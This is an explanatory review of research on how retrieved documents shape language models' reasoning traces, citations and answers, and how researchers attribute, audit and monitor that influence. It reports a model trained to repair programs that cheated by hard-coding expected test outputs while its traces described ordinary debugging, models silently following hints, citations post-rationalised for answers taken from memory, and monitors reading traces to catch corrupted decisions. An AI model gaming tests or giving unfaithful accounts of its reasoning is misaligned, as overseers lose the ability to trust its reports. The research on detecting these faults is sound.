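The software around the model also affects how much the trace matters. In a test from *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), researchers changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace in a document and had a model write a trace from the altered version. They then supplied the original document for the answer. The model repeated the false birthplace when it continued directly from the trace, but followed the document when a separate call asked for the answer. Telling the model to verify the trace didn't resolve most of these conflicts,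 but having it reason again did. A system that reuses an old trace after refreshing its documents could therefore give an outdated answer even with the current page in its prompt.

### Training the influence into the trace

Jia and colleagues used their three properties to design four training methods. All of them change reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several solutions and software adjusts its weights to favour those that earn a higher reward. The rewards stay the same, and only the adjustment differs:

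- Update mask: during the adjustment, the answer's tokens can't attend to the prompt.
- Gradient mask: the model computes normally, but the adjustment can't directly strengthen attention from the answer to the prompt.
- CoT gradient: only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the change in weights.
- FACT: the software disturbs the prompt's hidden states, which makes a shortcut from the prompt less dependable.

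The first test used arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, Gemma-3-1B learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often, and CoT gradient also helped it solve more of the problems with wrong hints.

In the second test, Gemma-3-4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded based only on tests it could see. With every method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, its traces described a normal search for errors. After the other three methods, the table usually appeared in the trace, where a monitor could find it.

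CoT gradient also worked on hints that were absent from training. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with this method on mathematics without hints, then given wrong hints in a test. It followed them about as often as the model with ordinary training did, but about 90% of the traces that followed a hint contained that hint.

These methods make shortcuts easier to see but don't reliably prevent them. The tested models had at most 12 billion parameters, and none of the tasks used retrieved documents. Some direct copying from documents is harmless, so training against the direct path might make an assistant write more without making it more honest.

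### What an auditor can infer from silence

How much we can infer from a reasoning trace that doesn't mention a document's content depends on what that content is. If it is a false fact that the model would need for its reasoning, the omission is some evidence that the model didn't use it. The omission is much weaker evidence when the document only states a conclusion, such as a forum post claiming that the shop never takes back lamps. A user's preference found in old emails may be the hardest case, because models often tailor their answers to it without recording the decision to do so.

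Automatic monitors show the same difference. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a small model either the trace or the response and asked whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the decision. Given a description of typical warning signs, the model caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's corrupted decisions from the trace and 23% from the response, while wrongly flagging 5% of clean cases. They wrote the description after studying the same data, so the monitor would probably do worse on new cases. Without the description, it caught 46% from the trace.

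Gema and colleagues found that reading the trace helped much less when the cue was a preference. Their monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, ranked a transcript that followed the preference above one that didn't about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the trace to the answer raised this rate by one or two points when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained about two points from the trace in both cases.

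An auditor who needs a firmer conclusion has to compare runs. Suppose the shop's assistant receives the current 30-day policy and the old 60-day one, accepts the 40-day-old lamp order, and never mentions the old policy in its trace. The auditor can run the question many times with and without the old policy. If the assistant accepts just as often without it, the old policy probably had little effect on the decision. It may still have changed the reasoning. *CUE-R* (2026) points out that altering one retrieved item can change the trace without changing whether the answer is correct.

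If acceptances become rarer, the auditor can cut each silent trace before it states a conclusion and have the assistant continue it in the prompt that omits the old policy. If the assistant accepts more often than when it reasons from scratch in that prompt, the written steps carry some of the influence, and comparing many traces may reveal how. If it doesn't, the old policy probably acted after the cut or through the direct path, and the earlier steps won't explain the decision. This test takes hundreds of runs for one question and requires a model whose traces the auditor can read and edit. If a service withholds its traces, the auditor can make only the first comparison.

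## Can an answer be traced to the passages that caused it?

Developers can often find the passages an answer depends on by removing text from the prompt and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. This works less well when several passages contain the same fact or when the model learned it in training. The model's own citations are weaker evidence, because a model can cite a passage that supports its answer without having used it.

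### Support and use

Many RAG systems have the model cite a passage by number after each claim. Suppose the shop's assistant writes "The 30 days run from delivery [2]", and passage 2 is the exceptions procedure. A customer who finds the rule in that passage has confirmed the claim, but still doesn't know whether the passage caused the assistant to make it. The assistant could have guessed the rule from what shops commonly allow, then picked a passage that agreed.

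*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that support a statement "corroborative" and sources that cause it "contributive". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. It calls a citation post-rationalised if the model already had the answer and only looked for a document that agreed. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same fault in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

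A customer checking one fact usually only needs to know that a passage supports the answer. The developer also needs to know whether the model used that passage, because correcting a help page won't fix an answer that came from the model's weights.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in three steps:

1. Have the model answer a question from five passages, with citations.
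2. Take a short phrase for which it cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. Ask again, and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, and questions from Natural Questions. When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages the model had cited for something else and 57% for passages it had judged relevant but hadn't cited.

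The paper's summary overstates this result by describing up to 57% of citations as post-rationalised. The percentages cover only new answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total. They also measure how often planted words attract a citation. A model that cites a page containing "Emperor penguin" for those words may still have taken its answer from the original page.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted every run. For each claim, they took four words from the model's own answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other datasets. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a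 Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one followed the planted words more often on one dataset (5.9% against 2.9%). The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

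They acknowledge that in all these results, citing the altered passage could count as following the prompt, since it told the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words are in that passage.

An experiment on a different model suggests why citations move so easily. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant sentence and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both runs. The values at the answer word mattered less than expected. They conclude that whether the model cites depends partly on matching names, in a process that can run in parallel with producing the answer. The main tests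 used one-sentence documents built from a template, so longer pages may involve other cues.

### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They adapted the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues, replacing a date or other number from the model's answer with a false one throughout the passages. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model then gave the false value, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original. They excluded replies that gave neither.

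By this measure, 1.2% of claims came from memory in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% in the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as they did for their other claims. In one case, the altered passages contained the year 1866, but the model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

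The rates depend on how far the new value is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues point out that a model that rejects an impossible date is behaving well. An earlier version of their test left the true date in the passages' titles, which raised this model's rate of answering from memory from 8.2% to 18.7%.

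The test can also miss claims that come from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. This shows that passages can override the model's memory, but not that they caused the original answers, because the original value was in both the passage and the model's memory, and either might have been enough.

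Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Such a checker couldn't tell which claims came from the first model's memory and which came from the passages. Given one of each, it rated the claim from memory as less supported about half the time, no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

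That argument holds for ordinary documents but doesn't explain this experiment's result. The altered passages no longer contained the value the model gave from memory, and the checker missed the contradiction. A better checker might catch these test cases, but it still couldn't detect when the model answers from memory and cites an unaltered passage that happens to match.

### ContextCite: scoring passages by random removal

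Instead of relying on the model's citations, ContextCite estimates how much each part of the context contributed to an answer:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random subset, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original answer, word for word. Convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
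4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random subsets, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sources that were present:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d·v_d

Here d is the number of sources, and vᵢ is 1 if source i was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't. The weight wᵢ is source i's attribution score.

Suppose the assistant accepts the lamp return, b is −2, the sentence about counting from delivery has a weight of 4, and all other weights are 0. Removing that sentence lowers the answer's log-odds from 2 to −2 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

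The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO also needs fewer runs than ordinary regression. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, so ordinary regression would have needed at least 99 runs to determine all the weights. ContextCite used 32 runs and found two sentences that were mainly responsible.

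Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that testing 32 removals takes 32 times as much compute as producing the original answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and one set is enough to score every statement in the answer.

The ContextCite paper tested the accuracy of its scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. It also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat the alternatives, which included attention weights, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. The method could also detect prompt injection. When a planted instruction had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

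These tests show that ContextCite predicts the effects of removing passages, but not that it identifies where a fact came from. Abbas and colleagues applied it to claims from Qwen2.5-7B and found that it did no better than chance at distinguishing claims based on memory from those based on the passages. If the model can produce a date from memory, removing the passage may hardly change the answer's probability, so a low score doesn't prove that the model didn't use the passage.

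The scores also apply to only one exact wording of the answer. A help page that supplied the phrase "we're happy to help" could get a high score for a sentence containing that phrase even if it didn't affect the decision to accept the return. To find out what affected the decision, a developer would have to score a short statement of it, such as "accept", or let the model write new answers after each removal.

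### Learning attributions from attention

ContextCite starts again with every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe a method called AT2 that does most of the work once per model. It uses the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. For each attention head h, let aₕᵢ be the total attention that the answer's tokens give to source i, averaged over those tokens. The score is

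score of source i = θ₁a₁ᵢ + θ₂a₂ᵢ + θ₃a₃ᵢ + …

with one term for each head. The coefficient θₕ expresses how useful head h is for attribution. AT2 learns these coefficients from removal experiments on 2,000 training examples, with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. Compared with 32 runs per answer for ContextCite, the training pays for itself after about 2,000 answers.

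AT2 was about as accurate as removing passages many times for each answer and fitting a new formula to the results. It worked on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging the attention of all heads gave poor results. Its coefficients did about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself.

AT2 combines hundreds of heads, so it can tolerate some whose roles change from one document to another, as happened in Gemma-2b. But its test datasets weren't designed around knowledge conflicts, where fixed coefficients might do worse.

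AT2 can also treat the sentences of a reasoning trace as sources. The researchers tested this "thought attribution" on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, with reading questions and questions about opinions on global issues. They scored how much each sentence of the trace, and of any context provided, contributed to the final response. AT2 again performed almost as well as the method that needs more compute.

A reasoning trace makes it harder to link an answer to a document, because the trace may already contain what the model took from the document. In an example from the ContextCite paper, a document gives a man's birth year as 1990, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the document may barely affect the second sentence, since the model can calculate the age from the first.

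The same would happen if the assistant's trace contained the line "28 days since delivery, so within the limit". Removing the exceptions procedure while keeping that line would measure only the procedure's direct effect on the answer. A developer could first find the lines of the trace that affected the answer, then find the passages that affected those lines. The AT2 experiments tested only the final response, so the accuracy of this two-step method is unknown.

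### Passages that repeat or complete each other

Suppose two retrieved passages both contain the 30-day limit, and the assistant's answer has a probability of 0.9 with either or both of them and 0.1 with neither. Removing just one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so a test that removes one at a time gives both a score of 0, even though together they raised the probability by 0.8.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoid this problem. To compute them, a developer adds the passages to the prompt one by one, credits each with the change it makes, and averages these credits over all possible orders. Passages 1 and 2 each get 0.8 when added first and 0 when added second, so each averages 0.4, and the shares add up to the full 0.8.

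Shapley values have a limitation too, since they can fail to distinguish redundant passages from passages that the model needs together. The table compares the redundant passages with a pair that the model needs together, such as a rule and the delivery date it applies to.

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
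| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score of each, removing one at a time | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, so a developer can't tell from them whether correcting one passage would change the answer. It would if both passages are needed, but if they are redundant, the developer has to correct both. Removing each passage separately, then both together, distinguishes the two cases.

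ContextCite falls between these methods. If it were fitted on every subset of the two redundant passages with no penalty, each passage would get a weight of about 2.2 in log-odds. Each additional copy would halve the weight, because a random draw would remove all the copies half as often. With ten copies, that would happen once in 1,024 draws, and the weight would be about 0.01. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggest checking the formula against a few removals that weren't used to fit it.

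Repetition is common in retrieval because neighbouring chunks often overlap, so the same sentence can enter the prompt twice. Evaluations may underrepresent cases where the evidence is repeated. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a method that finds the evidence for an answer by masking parts of a page and discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those with a second copy.

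Exact Shapley values require the answer's probability for every subset of the passages, which takes more than a million runs for 20 passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes them as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a calculation that takes less compute, in which a language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. This method assigns credit according to support, so a passage could receive credit even if the model that wrote the answer never used it.

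When a model has also memorized a fact that appears in a retrieved passage, nobody can easily remove that memory from the weights to compare the model's answers with and without the fact.

### Removing everything the model cited

In *Rethinking the Reranker*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cited documents as a group. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer from imperfect search results. The prompt required the model to cite documents in its reasoning, and part of the training reward depended on citing about two of them. They recorded which documents the model cited, then asked the same questions again, either without those documents or with only those documents. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. HotpotQA and Bamboogle contain questions that require combining facts.

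| Dataset | All retrieved documents | Cited documents removed | Only cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.9% | 20.4% | 47.3% |
| HotpotQA | 38.8% | 12.2% | 38.5% |
| Bamboogle | 39.6% | 15.3% | 40.1% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that correct answers depend heavily on the cited documents. The last column is important evidence for this, because it shows that removing all the uncited documents had almost no effect. The cited documents evidently contained most of the useful information.

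This doesn't show that each citation is faithful. A model that answered first and then cited pages containing its answer would also tend to cite the most useful documents, so removing them would also lower its accuracy. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a particular answer depended on the cited documents. On Natural Questions, the model still answered 20.4% correctly without them, either from memory or from the documents that remained.

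Removing the cited documents creates unusual prompts, which may cause part of the drop. On HotpotQA, the model scored 12.2% without the cited documents, while the original Qwen2.5-7B, before this training, scored 18.3% with no documents. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but the remaining documents may have led the model to wrong answers or made it rely less on what it learned in training. Replacing the cited documents with neutral text, or removing all documents, would help separate these effects.

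Removing single sentences can also distort a prompt by changing what the remaining sentences mean. Suppose a passage mentions John, then Charlie, and then what "he" does at weekends. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations.

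### From the passage to the reasoning

Even an accurate attribution score doesn't show how a passage changed the reasoning. The exceptions procedure would get a high score whether the assistant worked through its steps or merely copied the word "accept" from an example on the page. A passage can also change the reasoning and get a score near zero. If the parking policy made the assistant check its work less without changing the answer, removing the policy would have little effect on that answer's probability.

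A developer can see such changes only by comparing new traces, as in the tests of trace faithfulness. If the model runs its own searches, removing a document can also change what it searches for next.

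## What changes when the model searches several times?

When a model runs its own searches, each document it reads can change what it searches for and reads next. A document can therefore determine the answer without containing any part of it. Researchers measure this by replaying a run with one document removed, but several studies didn't check how much replays vary by chance. Methods for finding the search where a run went wrong often do little better than always picking the first search.

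### How one document redirects the search

In this design, agentic retrieval, the first results, D₁, influence the second query, q₂, which determines the next results, D₂:

D₁ → q₂ → D₂ → q₃ → D₃ → … → A

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example in which an agent needs two searches to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. The first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle as the governor but doesn't mention her party. The agent then searches for her name and finds the party. The first passage doesn't contain the answer, but without it the agent wouldn't know whose party to look up.

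The actual run may have been more complicated. The paper later shows that the agent read in its first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If both passages came from the same search, deleting the first passage would still have left the agent with her name and party.

A model's new queries can come from its own reasoning as well as from the documents it has retrieved. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and that share grew as the run went on. The documents may still have prompted some of those queries, since a useless page can lead a model to try an idea of its own. In *DeepStress* (2026), agents based on GPT models generally searched more when the documents were worse, while most open models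 built for search hardly changed how much they searched.

The order of the results can also affect which documents the model cites. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a results list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines put better pages first, so measuring the effect of order itself requires an experiment. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped two equally suitable documents and had the model rewrite only its final answer, the higher position raised the citation rate by 7.9 percentage points in one test and had no effect in another.

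That experiment kept the searches fixed, so it couldn't detect an effect on later queries. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the order of evidence affects final answers more when agents search for documents and open them than when they receive all the documents at the start.

### Deleting one document and replaying the run

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured these indirect effects with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, using up to four searches of Wikipedia and reading up to ten paragraphs from each. For every paragraph the agent read, they deleted that paragraph, kept everything before it, and let the agent continue from there. They then compared the replay with the original run in three ways:

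Δ_answer = F1(original) − F1(replay)

Δ_query = nDCG(original) − nDCG(replay)

Δ_effort = turns(replay) − turns(original)

F1 measures how far the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. nDCG measures how well the agent's next query ranks the paragraphs needed for the question, also from 0 to 1. Each difference is positive if the deleted paragraph had helped. To combine them, the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 over the range they observed:

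score = (Δ_answer + 1)/2 + (Δ_query + 1)/2 + (Δ_effort + 2)/5

A paragraph with no effect scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. If deleting a paragraph turns a correct answer into a wrong one, lowers the next query's nDCG from 0.8 to 0.3 and adds one turn, the paragraph scores 1 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.35. This choice of weights can produce odd results. A paragraph can score above 1.4 even if deleting it improves the answer, as long as the deletion adds enough turns.

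A document's usefulness is usually measured without an agent. A model answers the question once with only that document and once with no documents, and the gain in F1 is the measure. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between this measure and the replay score was −0.026, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report that 35.7% of the observations were "bridge" documents, which helped the agent but looked useless by the usual measure. They acknowledge that this isn't a separate finding. Only 3.3% of the observations looked useful by the usual measure and 36.9% helped the agent, so the share of bridge documents would be almost exactly the same if the two measures were unrelated.

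The usual measure could hardly have predicted anything here, because the model's average F1 was only 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the search system's own relevance scores, and the correlation was again close to zero. Relevance scores may still be useful to an agent, because the comparison covers only paragraphs that had already ranked near the top of a search and can't show how much worse the agent would do with low-ranked ones.

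One proposed explanation for the effect of bridge documents is that they supply names for the agent's next query. Names concentrated in the relevant paragraphs appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. But the count doesn't seem to exclude names already in the question, such as "Hawaii", which the agent might have used anyway. A further test of whether the names came from bridge documents in particular was inconclusive.

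### How much of the change is chance?

If an agent answers correctly in 80% of runs with or without a document, an original run and a replay without it will differ in correctness 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model always pick the most probable token (temperature 0) and using the same hardware throughout. They didn't replay any runs with nothing deleted, so the remaining variation is unknown.

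An agent's results may vary considerably between identical runs. *ReFold* (2026) points out that models' outputs still vary at temperature 0 when a server processes several requests together. It ran seven versions of an agent twice on the same 50 tasks. For six versions, between 5 and 11 tasks switched between success and failure, and for the other, 18 did. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 regenerate its answers from the same search results, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed. Live search engines add another source of variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) found that the same query can return different results moments later.

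Some of the variation in the replay data looks like noise. Deleting a paragraph often made the answer much better or much worse, and on average the answers improved slightly. Distracting paragraphs could explain some of the improvement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect the noise not to matter over so many observations. A large sample does reduce the effect of noise on an average, but noise in the individual scores weakens a measured correlation at any sample size. Noise would have to make up nearly all of the variation to hide a strong relationship, so their main result probably holds for this agent.

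*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how to run the missing control. Canale and Soulis test whether changing one action would have saved a failed run in a simulated online shop. They restore the run to the moment before that action and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the change. To measure a document's effect, developers would compare replays with the document to replays without it.

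Five altered and five unaltered replays give only a rough estimate for one document. But the control would add few extra replays to a study like *Bridge Evidence*, because all ten paragraphs from the same search could be compared with one set of unaltered replays.

Deletion also makes the prompt shorter, which can change the model's behaviour by itself. *IG-Search* (2026) trained a search agent by comparing its performance with and without the real documents. Training worked better when the comparison replaced the documents with random ones (an average score of 0.430) than when it removed them (0.403).

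*LOTAPO* (2026) blanks out one search and its results, leaves the rest of the run unchanged, and recomputes the probability of the correct answer. This takes much less computing than replaying the run, but it misses how one search affects later ones. In the Hawaii example, blanking out the first search would leave the passage about Lingle's party in the prompt, so the first search could look unimportant.

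### Effects beyond the answer

*Bridge Evidence* adds the three effects it measures into a single number. *CUE-R* keeps several effects separate, although it tests models that receive the results of only one search. *CUE-R* removes one document, replaces it with a passage that doesn't support the answer, or adds a second copy of it. It then measures changes in correctness, in the model's stated confidence, and in whether the documents the model lists as used are the ones that contain the evidence.

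Removing the document lowered Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on 200 HotpotQA questions from 58.5% to 28.5%, and replacing it lowered accuracy to 27.0%. Adding a copy of it did not change accuracy, but sometimes changed which documents the model listed. In 7 of the 51 questions with two supporting documents, the two were redundant, so only removing both did harm.

*CUE-R* also reports a "trace divergence" between the two runs:

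D = 0.5 × change in the list of used documents + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × change in confidence

This measure covers less than its name suggests because it excludes the reasoning text. It also rises automatically when a listed document disappears. If a model lists two documents, losing one changes half of the combined list, so D is at least 0.25 even if the model does everything else the same.

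The framework has a category for documents that help the model recover from an earlier mistake, but *CUE-R* can't reliably identify them from a single search.

### Finding the search that went wrong

For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed agent runs from eight open models. The runs averaged 65,100 tokens, three quarters of which were search results and web pages. Nearly half of the text the agents wrote came after the decisive mistake. In 77.2% of the runs, the agent's main error was mishandling what it had found rather than failing to look for the key evidence.

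To test whether a method can locate such mistakes, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults at known steps. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly, altered the results of its first, second or third search, and had the agent continue from there. If the final answer was wrong, each method had to name the altered step. Some faults were easy to see, such as missing, irrelevant or outdated documents. Others changed a single fact in a relevant document. The methods worked as follows:

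- Coverage check: name the earliest step whose documents contain too little of the correct answer.
- Model as judge: have a language model read the run and name the step.
- Repair only: redo one search with clean documents, keep all the later steps, and see whether the answer becomes correct.
- Repair and rerun: redo one search, then let the agent repeat all the later steps.

All four methods received the correct answer, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have. The table shows how often each identified the right step.

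| Method | Visible fault, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Changed fact, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage check | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model as judge | 26% | 25% | 43% | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair only | 51% | 25% | 48% | 88% | 59% | not tested |
| Repair and rerun | not tested | not tested | not tested | 92% | 14% | not tested |
| Failed runs | 43 | 36 | 21 | 91 | 51 | 35 |

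The coverage check almost always named step 1, because the first search for a multi-step question rarely returns the final answer. For the visible faults, always naming step 1 would have been right in 43 of 100 cases, compared with 41 for the best method, repair only.

Repair and rerun tries the earliest step first and stops at the first repair that works, which probably explains its 14%. If the fault is at step 2, repairing step 1 makes the agent repeat step 2 with clean documents. This removes the fault, so the method wrongly identifies step 1 as the source. Starting with the last step should reduce this problem, and Pothuru and colleagues plan to test other orders.

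In one example, the agent had to find the president of a country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second step, and the agent replied that the documents didn't provide the president's name. Only the "repair only" method correctly identified the step with the error. A person's name in place of a country is easier to notice than most real errors, such as a 60-day limit in place of a 30-day one.

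Most of the altered runs still ended in a correct answer. Agents recovered from over 80% of the visible faults. They recovered from about 70% of the changed facts at steps 1 and 2, but only 27% at step 3. The experiment left the collection unchanged, so a later search could return the correct text. An outdated page in the shop's own collection, however, would keep appearing in search results. Pothuru and colleagues haven't yet rerun the agent without a fault, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

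Planted faults have a known location but may not resemble real ones. Liang and colleagues used real failures. A model suggested candidates for the decisive step in each, and a person then marked it. Their best method, which combines three separate reviews by GPT-5.5, identified the exact step in 44.9% of runs. It also produced advice for the agent. When Kimi-K2.6 resumed its failed runs from the suspected step with that advice, it corrected 17.4% of them, compared with 9.4% when it started again from scratch. Resuming from the same step with a general reminder to think carefully corrected only 5.6%, so locating the step helped little without a good explanation of the mistake.

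### Searching in the middle of a reasoning trace

A model that reasons at length may discover only partway through that it lacks a fact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, describe a system that decides at the end of each reasoning step whether to search. It first calculates an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 0.40 × self-doubt + 0.35 × poor coverage + 0.25 × disagreement

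The system measures self-doubt by asking the model how confident it is in its current conclusion. It measures poor coverage by how sparse or ambiguous the collection is on the names in that step, and disagreement by how much three alternative continuations differ. A small trained network uses the score, the reasoning so far and the earlier searches to decide whether to search. If it decides to search, the system pauses the model, adds the retrieved text after the unfinished reasoning, and has the model continue.

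Guo and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps, with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| When the system searches | F1 | Searches per question | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 | 0 | 8,432 |
| Once, before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 | 9,156 |
| At fixed intervals | 65.4 | 3.4 | 11,284 |
| When the trained network decides | 71.2 | 1.8 | 9,489 |

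The network had trained on questions from the same dataset, which gave it an advantage. Trained on HotpotQA instead, it still scored 68.9.

Guo and colleagues argue that badly timed searches disrupt reasoning. They attribute 31% of 847 failures to searches that came while the model was still exploring approaches and led it to settle on an idea too early. Searches were also spread more evenly through failed traces than through successful ones, but harder questions could cause both the even spread and the failures.

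Their best evidence is a test in which the system searched at random moments. It made the same number of searches, but F1 fell from 71.2 to 62.7. Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of interrupting the model, because the system writes each query from the current reasoning step, so a search at the wrong moment also uses the wrong query. Inserting the same documents at different points in the same reasoning trace would separate the two effects.

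## Can developers predict the effect before deployment?

Developers can estimate the average effect of retrieved text before release by running the system on realistic questions with and without it. They can't yet predict how a new document will change a reasoning trace without running the model on that document. Some forecasts made from a model's hidden states are accurate, but the published tests of them don't cover the effect of retrieved text.

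### Forecasting the answer from hidden states

By the time a model has read a prompt, its hidden states contain some information about the coming reply. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, found that simple classifiers could read the reply's length and number of reasoning steps from them. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained a second network, the metamodel, to forecast the hidden states of the answer itself:

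1. Run Qwen3.5-9B on 500,000 prompts from real chats, and save its hidden states at layer 18 as it reads each prompt.
2. Have it answer each prompt four times, and average the layer's hidden states over all the tokens of each answer.
3. Train the metamodel to predict the answer's average state from the prompt's states.

The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always guessing the average over all prompts. On new prompts from the same collection, a small neural network scored 0.87 and a linear formula 0.78. On two unfamiliar collections, the neural network scored 0.73 and 0.68. Two other metamodels forecast how much the answers to one prompt would vary. Both overestimated the variation, by 30% to 53% on familiar prompts and by almost 100% on one unfamiliar collection.

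The forecasts also kept some information about behaviour. He and Jiralerspong trained classifiers to recognise behaviours such as deception from the states of real answers, then applied them to the forecast states. With the neural network's forecasts, this method worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's states in all four groups of behaviours, though some of the gains were small.

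The prompt's states can come from a different model than the one whose answers are being predicted. With 100,000 training prompts, the states of the older Qwen2.5-7B predicted Qwen3.5's answers with an R² of 0.81, against 0.86 for Qwen3.5's own states. For Gemma 4, the corresponding scores were 0.82 and 0.85. But the forecasts did poorly at identifying which prompts would make Gemma's answers vary, and they overestimated the average variation by more than a factor of two.

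If another model's reading of the prompt works almost as well, much of what the metamodel predicts is probably the answer's subject and form. A developer wants to predict a much finer difference, between answers to the same lamp question with and without the parking policy in the prompt. A high R² over thousands of unrelated prompts doesn't show that the metamodel can detect that difference.

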